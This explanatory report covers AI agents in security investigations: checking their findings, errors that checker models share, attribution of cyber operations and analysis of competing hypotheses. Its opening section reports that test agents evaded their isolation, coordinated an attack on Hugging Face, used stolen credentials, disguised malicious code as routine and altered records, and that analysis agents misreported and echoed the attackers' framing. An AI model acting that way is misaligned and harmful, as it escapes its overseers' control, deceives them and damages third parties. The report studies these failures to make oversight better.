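METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a frank account of an investigation with far more evidence than the investigators could read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six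 days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done and why.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read the analysis alone. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the message-board entries were hard to understand out of context, and the AI-written analysis was often hard to follow. They concluded that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

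The investigators noticed some of the mistakes late. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and nobody realised for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, it found some good examples, but many of its claims proved unfounded when checked. The investigators made mistakes too. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the attackers' projects, but it was part of an agent's name.

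More subtly, the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound like a routine test. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had approval from the message board, but that approval came from the other attackers.

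The same thing could easily happen in an ordinary threat investigation. Quillmere's staff might describe their work to the chatbot as "community engagement", and an agent that has read hundreds of their messages might repeat the phrase in its report. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had an extra reason for caution because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was doing the analysis. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

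The investigators' most useful check began with evidence that no analysis agent had chosen. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%, so the investigators had been studying the attack without most of the evidence.

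OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, though the investigators already had some of them. This time an agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to the agent that probably wrote them, but couldn't trace the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the message-board activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a figure slightly below 95%.

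This check is a good one to delegate because each answer is a specific place in a transcript, which a person can open in seconds. It would also work for the bridge accounts. The reviewer could take 20 random logins from the two internet addresses and see whether the finding accounts for each one.

The investigators also checked their timeline. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so analysis agents estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew, hiding each time and estimating it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The larger test was weighted towards parts of the transcripts with plenty of clues, and even there the worst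 estimate was off by about nine hours. A claim about the order of two events might therefore still need its own check.

The agents under investigation had also altered some of the records, so investigators should check important records against copies the agents couldn't access.

The investigators say in the report where they ran out of time. They ran twelve AI searches across all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, but had little time to read the results of three. When they found that a model couldn't reliably distinguish two kinds of message, they merged the categories in their charts. There is no way to know how many of the agents' errors they missed. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the agents made, but also that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

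### How accurate AI investigators are

Tests with known answers give a better idea of how often agents go wrong, though the results vary enormously. The agent in *SIR-Bench* caught nearly all the real attacks. The benchmark also measures whether an agent investigates or merely repeats the alert, by counting the relevant facts it finds that weren't in the alert. An AI judge gives credit only for concrete forensic evidence. The agent found an average of 5.67 such facts per case. That is encouraging, but Amazon Web Services built both the test and the agent.

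The five designs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* did far worse, missing between 40.4% and 70.2% of attacks. They all used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is now well behind the best, so those rates are probably out of date. The more lasting result is that the way the work was organised made a large difference. The researchers built a sixth system, AIDA, with the same model. One agent decides what to look for and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third either rules on it or asks for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the case. It missed 3.1% of the attacks but passed 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs.

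However, the test was easier than it sounds. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Attacks and harmless alerts rarely separate so neatly in real queues, so AIDA may not match its 3.1% on harder cases. The failures of the five ordinary designs are still informative, because those designs missed attacks that this crude method would have caught.

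A Norwegian experiment found an even larger effect from a fixed workflow. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small language models a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", about a web server that was under attack. In the simple version, each model received the alert and a short overview of the network logs, then gave a verdict. In the workflow version, the model first chose from a set of prepared database queries and ran a compulsory keyword search. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third either gave a verdict or triggered another round. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

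| Verdict during the attack | Overview only | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0% | 92.5% |
| Uncertain | 66% | 5.75% |
| Harmless | 34% | 1.75% |

These are averages across the four models. The paper's text states that without the workflow every model wrongly called the attack harmless, but its results show that about two-thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain". The difference matters because a case marked uncertain can go to a person, whereas one marked harmless gets closed.

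The experiment is good evidence that a model needs to examine the logs before it judges an alert. It is weaker evidence that the workflow should be fixed, because the researchers didn't compare it with an agent that could choose its own searches. All the attack runs used the same half hour of logs, so they show how consistently the models handled one attack but not how they would handle others. On logs from a quiet period, the workflow rarely raised a false alarm (2 runs in 400), but it correctly cleared the activity in only 56.5% of runs. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but called the harmless activity uncertain every time, so it would save a team no work on harmless alerts like this one.

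### Using a second AI as a checker

If people can't trace every claim, another AI could do it for them, but the least promising way is to ask an agent to review its own work in the same conversation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested two such designs. In the first, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. In the second, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Most of the first design's changes involved no new evidence, so the agent was just reinterpreting what it had already read.

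A separate checker did better. AIDA's judge, which is given the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, overturned 31 of that agent's verdicts, and all 31 reversals were correct. *CORTEX* (2025) similarly reports that a team of specialised agents that cross-checked each other's claims produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent.

But all 31 of the judge's corrections cleared harmless alerts that the first agent had called attacks, and none caught an attack it had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone and the full team each caught 50 of 54 attacks, but the team raised one false alarm and the first agent raised five. AIDA's low miss rate therefore seems to come mainly from how the first agent investigates. In a test on a different attack, the first agent ran a search that returned only the original alert, and both checkers, which couldn't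 run their own searches, accepted its conclusion that nothing was wrong. A checker that sees only the evidence the first agent collected can't easily notice what is missing.

The value of a second checker also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong findings. If their errors are independent, both miss the same finding 1% of the time. If they always fail on the same findings, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share each checker misses and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

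*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides some realistic values for *r*. Nine language models from seven developers judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

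| Correlation between errors | Wrong findings that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.16 (lowest pair) | 2.4% |
| 0.39 (average) | 4.5% |
| 0.60 (highest pair) | 6.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

In an average pair, the second checker would catch about half of the errors the first one missed, but a team that assumed the two were independent would expect it to catch nine-tenths. Adding more models helps little. Kohli calculated that the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

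These figures come from short language puzzles on which each model was wrong about a third of the time, and people disagree about some of the answers. The correlation could be higher or lower for threat investigations. The five agent designs give a rough idea of it there, although they all used the same model. All five missed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, their individual miss rates would have led to about nine attacks missed by all five.

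A second model from a different company may still miss the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the mistakes of more accurate models tend to be more alike. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, but a second accurate model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

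Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

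That suggests a second AI is better used to find disagreements for a person to resolve. Among the five agent designs, the best one caught 134 of the 225 attacks. If a team had sent reviewers every alert that any of the five flagged as an attack, it would have caught 199. It would also have sent them 143 harmless alerts out of 1,022, which may be acceptable when a missed case is serious. Agreement between two AIs deserves much less weight, particularly when they agree that nothing is wrong.

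The checker should not see the first agent's verdict, for much the same reason that a human reviewer shouldn't. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer when it already leans towards that answer. Two similar models that see each other's answers are therefore especially likely to end up making the same mistake. For the bridge accounts, a team could give the second AI the raw logs and a neutral question, such as who used these two addresses in March, and let it run its own searches. A person would then check the records wherever its answer differed from the first agent's finding.

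A human reviewer's mistakes are also likely to be more independent than another model's. The nine AI judges were worth a little over two votes, while Kohli's figures for human annotators on the same measure were between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human majority also determined which answers counted as correct. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary loses much of this advantage, because any mistake in the summary becomes the reviewer's mistake too.

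## Testing a claim about who is behind an operation

A reviewer can confirm every record in a finding and still not know who is responsible. In the bridge case, message 713 contains Quillmere's staff rota, and Quillmere holds one of the two internet addresses, but the claim that Quillmere runs the accounts is an inference from those records. If the agent also proposed that a foreign government had hired Quillmere, the same records would not support that.

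### Levels of attribution

A claim about who is behind an operation can stop at any of four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One operator runs the accounts | Shared logins, devices, payments or unpublished text, with ordinary reasons for sharing ruled out | Whether anyone has seen this operator before |
| The operator is a known group | Overlap with the group's earlier operations in things outsiders can't easily get, such as private servers or unreleased malware | Who the group's members work for, since its name may be only an analyst's label for activity that looks connected |
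| The group belongs to a company or government unit | Records that tie named people to the organisation, and the organisation to the work, such as contracts or internal messages | Who the company's client is, or whether an employee was working on the side |
| A state directs the operation | Evidence of orders, payment or control | Which officials approved it |

Naming a unit of a government comes close to naming the state, but naming a company doesn't.

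Investigators don't always establish these claims in order. Targets and working hours may point to a country even when nobody can tell which group is responsible. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025), a paper on automated attribution, describes the 4C framework, which therefore treats naming a nation as less specific than naming a person or organisation.

It is easy to mistake a link to a country for a link to its government. An operation can come from Russia and serve Russian interests without anyone in the Russian government having ordered it. A volunteer, a criminal looking for favour or a marketing firm with a private client could all produce the same posts. The reviewer of a finding that an operation is "Russian" should ask whether the word refers to where the operators are, what language they speak or who gives them orders.

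### What AI companies claim and what they publish

The wording of two reports from 2026 shows how far investigators were willing to go in naming who was behind an operation. The first four cases in the table are from Anthropic's September report on misuse. The other report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), concerns a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute.

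| Case | Attribution | Main evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; customers unconfirmed | Web addresses registered from France within ten weeks; shared hosting that led to one operator account |
| Hacking group GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators "likely residing in Changsha" | Two operators identified as students at a university in the same province |
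| Espionage actor GTG-20006 | "Consistent with public reporting" that links it to Midnight Blizzard | A Russian-speaking operator; targets in Ukraine and Europe; custom hacking tools |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | "Russian state-directed covert operation" | Coordination with Russian state media; a link to an organisation reportedly under Russian intelligence control |
| International Burke Institute | Accounts "very likely originated in Russia" | Prompts in Russian; attempts to hide signs of Russian; a translation error on the institute's website |

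The fake news case is the best example of claiming no more than the evidence supports. Anthropic saw signs that the work might serve customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But it said it couldn't confirm who the customers were and had found no evidence that any government directed the work.

It is harder to tell who GTG-10007 was working for. Its operators scouted foreign government networks and collected military documents that would interest a state. But two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, and Anthropic says the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. They could have been working for the state, for a contractor or for their own careers. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but doesn't name an agency behind it, which seems right.

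The most far-reaching claim is that the Russian state directed the work in the Central African Republic. The actor worked daily with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS, which is much better evidence of state involvement than the Russian language or pro-Russian opinions would be. Anthropic also linked the actor to Politology, an influence organisation that it says Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service is believed to have taken over in late 2023. That link is the most important evidence for state direction, but the case study describes it in much less detail than the actor's routine.

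OpenAI's claim covers only the operators' location. It doesn't name a company, agency or sponsor, and it says it can't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. That is careful, but outsiders can't fully check even the location. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so someone there could also have written prompts in Russian. OpenAI says the operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, because it doesn't allow access from Russia. It may well have account records that settle the question, but it didn't publish them. An internal reviewer should ask to see those records, because the published indicators alone don't rule out a Russian speaker in another country.

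### Shared tools and planted clues

Attackers often use the same software. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely shared hacking tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit had already made groups harder to tell apart before AI agents were in use. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for running hacking agents, or something derived from it. Finding PentAGI on a server is therefore weak evidence of who put it there.

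The reviewer should ask who else could have had the tool on the day of the attack. A group may keep a tool private for years before someone leaks or copies it, and an agent that relies on an old report may still treat the tool as the group's own.

A clue can also be a deliberate fake. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it resembled earlier malware from the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, and some analysts saw links to Chinese hackers. One file contained a hidden block of data that exactly matched one from Lazarus malware. Such blocks record which programming tools built a file. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had built this file with newer tools than the block recorded, which showed that someone had copied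 the block in. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, over this and other attacks.

The forgery worked for a while because the match was exact and technical, so it seemed like something an attacker wouldn't think to fake. Kaspersky exposed it by comparing the clue with other parts of the same file. A reviewer can make similar comparisons with chatbot accounts. If the prompts are in Korean, for instance, the reviewer can check whether the working hours, payment details and mistakes also fit a Korean speaker. Evidence that would have been hard to fake or that the operator tried to hide deserves more weight, although a clever operator might pretend to hide something too.

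Language models don't seem to be good at recognising false flags, which are clues planted to blame someone else. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.68, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Newer models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume that an agent has considered deception just because its report doesn't mention any.

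### Borrowed labels and repeated evidence

Investigators routinely compare their findings with earlier reports, and they should. But if they take a label from a report, they can't also count that report as confirmation of the label.

The wording around GTG-20006 shows how a claim about who is behind an operation can sound more certain when it is repeated. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* changed Anthropic's "consistent with public reporting" to "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard". Anthropic had described agreement with other people's conclusions, but the news story describes a match in behaviour. An AI agent searching the web later could find and cite the original reporting, Anthropic's report and the news story. If Anthropic had relied partly on the original reporting, the agent would have fewer than two independent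 sources.

Something similar can happen when a tip starts an investigation. Anthropic looked into the radio operation after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. Anthropic says their reporting also "independently confirmed" who the people in the network were. That confirmation is useful because it was independent of Anthropic's logs, but it came from the same organisations as the tip. If they had identified someone wrongly, the same error could have affected both the tip and the confirmation.

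The reviewer can trace each label back to the first person who used it and check what evidence that person had. Five reports that all rely on one blog post count as one source.

Several indicators can amount to a single piece of evidence. Suppose an agent reports that two fake news sites share a server, an internet address and a security certificate. All three may come with one hosting package, so they may not be independent links. If the hosting company sells that package to hundreds of customers, all three are weak evidence that the same operator runs both sites.

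A less obvious kind of double counting comes from the search that found the accounts. If an agent searches for accounts that resemble the Chinese network Spamouflage, every account it returns will resemble Spamouflage. The resemblance is a good reason to open the case. But if investigators base their starting estimate on the share of such past cases that turned out to be Spamouflage, that estimate already includes the resemblance, and they can't count it again.

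### What one company can see

An AI company sees an operation's content being written and a social media platform sees it being posted, but neither normally sees the contract or payments behind it. Anthropic says it can't see influence operations once they go live, so it relies on public research and other companies' data. Similarly, OpenAI could see the social media posts that promoted the Burke Institute, but its models didn't produce the articles and country reports on the institute's website.

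A company may see only part of an operation, which can distort its findings in two ways. It may mistake that part for the centre of the operation, when the accounts on its service belong to a junior contractor. It may also treat missing evidence as meaningful. If the operators never mention a client on those accounts, there may be no client, or they may discuss clients by phone.

Stolen access complicates even the first level of attribution. Customers who build software on an AI model use an API key, a kind of password that identifies them to the AI company. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist collected other people's keys and rotated between them, so the attack traffic was mixed with the real owners' traffic. An investigator who relied on the account names would have blamed the owners for the attack.

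The bridge investigators could ask the social media platform whether the accounts that posted the 212 comments share devices or payments, and ask Quillmere's hosting company who else uses its network. They should ask to see the records, because if the platform replies only that it "also links the accounts to Quillmere", it might be repeating what the chatbot company told it a week earlier.

### What AI changes

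For decades, investigators took sophisticated hacking as a sign of a state and crude hacking as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, citing cases such as the hacktivist with the stolen keys, who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine of tens of millions of rows of leaked personal data. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters breached a software provider and took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

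These cases show that people without a state's resources can now run operations that look like a state's. They don't show how much weaker sophistication has become as evidence of state involvement, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of state operations and 6% of others used to look sophisticated, making sophistication ten times as common among state operations. If AI raises the 6% to 40%, sophistication is only one and a half times as common among state operations, even though states are as skilled as before.

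In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The median account used AI for 16 attack techniques, a range that they say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. They also gave each account a risk score based on the actor, the help the model gave and the possible impact. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The study assessed how dangerous the actors were, not who they were, so it supports Anthropic's point about attribution only indirectly.

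AI may also make it easier to imitate a particular group. Balassone and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents the public profiles of five state hacking groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The agents attacked two simulated networks that AI agents were defending. On the simulated company network, where they got furthest, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that this undermines attribution based on attackers' techniques.

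The experiment doesn't quite establish that. A group's profile can include techniques that almost any attacker would use, so the overlap is evidence of imitation only if it is clearly higher than the overlap with the other four groups. It also measured overlap with profiles, not whether experienced investigators would name the wrong group. None of the agents broke in through targeted phishing emails, used custom malware or covered their tracks, all of which an investigator would look for. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agents.

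Its other result is more useful to a reviewer. All five imitations started with the same scanning and password guessing, and in eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software. The groups' profiles contained no instructions to do that. Two attacks may therefore look alike because the same AI model carried them out, even if the people who instructed it have no connection to each other.

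Investigators used to learn a lot from awkward phrasing in posts, but a language model can now write fluent English for anyone. The operators behind the Burke Institute accounts told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. They were less careful on the institute's website, where an article called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called this alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

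A language error in an article is a good clue to the language of whoever drafted it, but that person may not be the operator. In a sample of 36 articles linked to experts on one site, OpenAI found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. A reviewer should therefore check that the operator wrote the text before using a language error as evidence about them.

AI companies have an advantage here because they can see the prompts as well as the finished text. The Burke Institute operators wrote their prompts in Russian, and the supposed Hong Kong consultants wrote theirs in simplified Chinese. A social media platform would have seen only fluent English. But prompts are also becoming easier to fake, since an operator who expects an investigation can have another model translate them first.

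### How well language models name groups

An agent that has gathered this evidence will often suggest which group is responsible, and researchers have tested how often such suggestions are right. They usually remove the group's name from a published report and ask a model to supply it. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues did this with 100 reports in *AthenaBench* (2025). Rani and Shukla used 30 reports and let the model consult a library of 2,199 others. Meng and colleagues built scenarios from existing tests and threat databases, and *CyLens* (2025) compared general models with specialised ones.

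| Test | Model | Correct | Could the answers have been in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% (63% with web search) | Yes; the reports were public, with no stated cut-off date |
| Rani and Shukla | GPT-4o with a library of reports | 63% for the group, 87% for the country | Unlikely; the reports came out after the model's training data ended |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 89% | Probably, since many of the sources were public |
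| *CyLens* | GPT-4o / CyLens-8B | 40% / 84% | Unclear |

The scores are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Meng and colleagues' 89% is for linking activity to a known actor. Part of their material began as multiple-choice questions, which are easier than naming one group out of more than 150. GPT-5 scored 71% on a separate task in the same study, matching activity to a campaign.

Rani and Shukla did the most to keep the answers out of the training data, but they counted a model as correct if any of three attempts was right. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 66% under that rule if its attempts were independent. The test also used only 30 reports, so the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

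The effect of web search in *AthenaBench* deserves some suspicion. Alam and colleagues reworded the reports to make the originals harder to find, and people checked that no giveaways remained. But their example still includes the names of three malware families and several exact web addresses. A model with a search engine could look these up, find the original report and copy its label. An investigator could reasonably do the same, but this doesn't show that the model could attribute an operation nobody has written about.

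Training a model on a report doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on extracting information from 350 full-length reports, averaging about 3,000 words. The models did poorly, even though the reports covered groups known by 2020 and should have been familiar.

Tests built from published reports can also reward wrong answers, because the answer key is whatever name the publisher used. If a security company blamed the wrong group, a model that repeats the mistake gets a point. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight sets of cybersecurity tests and had an automated checker examine 998 questions on which models disagreed with the answer key. The checker found the key wrong on 238 of them. The overall error rate should be much lower, since these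 questions were already suspicious.

Berriche and colleagues ran newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that rankings depend heavily on how a test is scored. They compared two pairs of similar tasks from *AthenaBench* and an earlier benchmark. Assuming no ties, the tasks in each pair would rank any two models in the same order only about 62–65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the reason was that security companies give the same group different names, and the benchmarks treated these aliases differently, so a model can lose a point for a correct answer. A team choosing a model for attribution would do better to test models on its own closed cases than to rely on a published ranking.

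When models name the wrong group, they usually pick another group from the same country, which is why they do better at naming countries than groups. In one of Rani and Shukla's cases, the system blamed APT29, which works for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, for an operation by APT28, which works for the GRU. Its reasons included phishing, stolen accounts and government targets, all of which fit both groups. In another case, it mistook one North Korean group, Lazarus, for another, Kimsuky, because the targets were South Korean, although Lazarus also attacks South Korea.

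Models also give too much weight to shared infrastructure. In an example from Meng and colleagues, an agent attributed suspicious traffic to the malware QakBot because the indicators were similar, but the traffic came from a different program, IcedID. In another, it linked the same activity to two groups because its sources conflicted.

It isn't obvious from a system's written explanation whether it has named the right group. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o grade the prose of the system's explanations, which averaged 8.7 out of 10 for coherence and 8.6 for informativeness, but the system's best score for naming the group was 63%.

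A model's answer is more useful as a shortlist. GPT-4o's score rose to 73% when Rani and Shukla let it give two names instead of one. A reviewer could ask the agent for its two best candidates and the records that fit only one of them. In the APT28 case, those records would not include the phishing.

### Combining the indicators

Even when each indicator is sound, people can easily overestimate what several of them prove together. Calculating the odds helps avoid this. Suppose a chatbot company finds accounts that wrote phishing emails to foreign defence officials, and asks whether a particular state directed them. One in five similar past cases were state-directed, so the odds of state direction start at 1 to 4.

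Each indicator then multiplies the odds by a factor equal to how many times more common the indicator is in state-directed operations than in others. If 60% of state-directed operations keep that country's office hours and 20% of other operations do, the factor is 3. Suppose the accounts also go quiet on the country's public holidays, which on its own has a factor of 3, and use a hacking tool that earlier reports tied to the state's hackers, which has a factor of 4.

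| | Treated as independent | Allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 3 | 3 |
| Public holidays | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hacking tool | 4 | 1.5 |
| Combined factor | 36 | 5.4 |
| Odds of state direction | 9 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |
| Probability | 90% | about 57% |

To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 9/10.

The first column is wrong because office hours and holidays are largely the same evidence. Both suggest someone with an ordinary job in that country, and most people who keep its office hours also take its holidays, whoever employs them. If 90% of state-directed operations that keep office hours also stop for holidays, and 75% of other operations that keep those hours do too, the factor for holidays is only 1.2. The tool is also weaker evidence than it looked because anyone can download it. Correcting for both lowers the conclusion from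 "very likely" to barely "likely" on the ICD 203 scale.

The factors are estimates, and a team will rarely have enough solved cases to measure them. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one in ten similar cases had been state-directed, the same indicators would give a probability of about 38%. The calculation should also include evidence against the claim. If the accounts also sold stolen credit cards, and such sales are half as common in state-directed operations as in others, the 57% would fall to about 40%.

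The reviewer can also remove one indicator at a time to see which matters most. Removing the tool lowers the probability to about 47%. Removing the office hours lowers it only to about 53%, because the holidays no longer repeat another clue and so count for their full factor of 3. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the tool first, starting with whether it is the same program as in the earlier reports and when it became public.

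## Weighing alternative explanations with structured techniques

The odds calculation compares one claim with all the alternatives combined, and those alternatives can be very different. An account that no state directs might belong to a criminal, a contractor or a student, and a company would treat each differently. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider such alternatives but doesn't say how. OpenAI's investigators describe trying to rule out innocent explanations.

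The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) explains the problem ACH was meant to solve. Analysts tend to pick the answer that seems most likely, look for supporting evidence, and stop when they find some. They usually find some because most evidence fits more than one explanation.

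### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List every plausible explanation, ideally with colleagues who see the case differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be in the records but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
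4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and set aside evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Look for evidence against each explanation. The one with the least against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong, misleading or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the rejected ones.
8. Say in advance what new evidence would change the conclusion.

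Heuer thought the third step was the most important and the easiest to get wrong. Evidence has diagnostic value only if it makes some explanations more likely than others. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but is little help in working out which illness it is.

In the first step, analysts must also distinguish an unproven explanation from a disproved one. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign of a test that India was trying to hide.

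### A worked matrix

Suppose an agent flags an account whose user asked a chatbot for a phishing page, which imitates a real login page to capture passwords, and for code that exploits a software flaw. In its draft, the agent calls the user a criminal. The reviewer adds two other explanations: the user may be a security tester authorised by a company to attack its systems, or a student learning how attacks work.

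In the invented matrix below, 0 means the evidence fits the explanation or has no bearing on it, −1 means it fits badly, and −2 means it fits very badly.

| No. | Evidence | Criminal | Authorised tester | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for a copy of a bank's login page | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Asked for exploit code for a known flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Said that the work was authorised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
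| 4 | Pays for the account with a security firm's card | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Asked how to send captured passwords to an anonymous chat channel | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | Pasted in 300 staff email addresses from 40 companies | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | Corrected mistakes in the chatbot's exploit code | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| | Total | −1 | −3 | −5 |

The agent flagged the account because of the first two items, but they fit all three explanations. The third item does too, because a criminal would also claim to have permission. If the agent's draft rested only on these items, it would give no reason to prefer "criminal" to "student", however alarming the requests sounded.

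The 300 addresses are the main evidence against the tester explanation, since a tester usually attacks one client at a time. If the 40 companies were subsidiaries of one client, item 6 would no longer count against that explanation, and its total would rise to −1, the same as the criminal explanation's. The reviewer should therefore find out who owns the companies before rechecking anything else. For the eighth step, the reviewer could note that written confirmation directly from the client, not through the user, would reverse the conclusion.

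Heuer treated the count of contrary evidence as a rough guide and told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Later versions of ACH turned the count into a formula in which analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that this formula ignores supporting evidence and gives no guidance on base rates. For example, the matrix above would look the same even if ten testers made requests like these for every criminal who did.

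### Does it make people more accurate?

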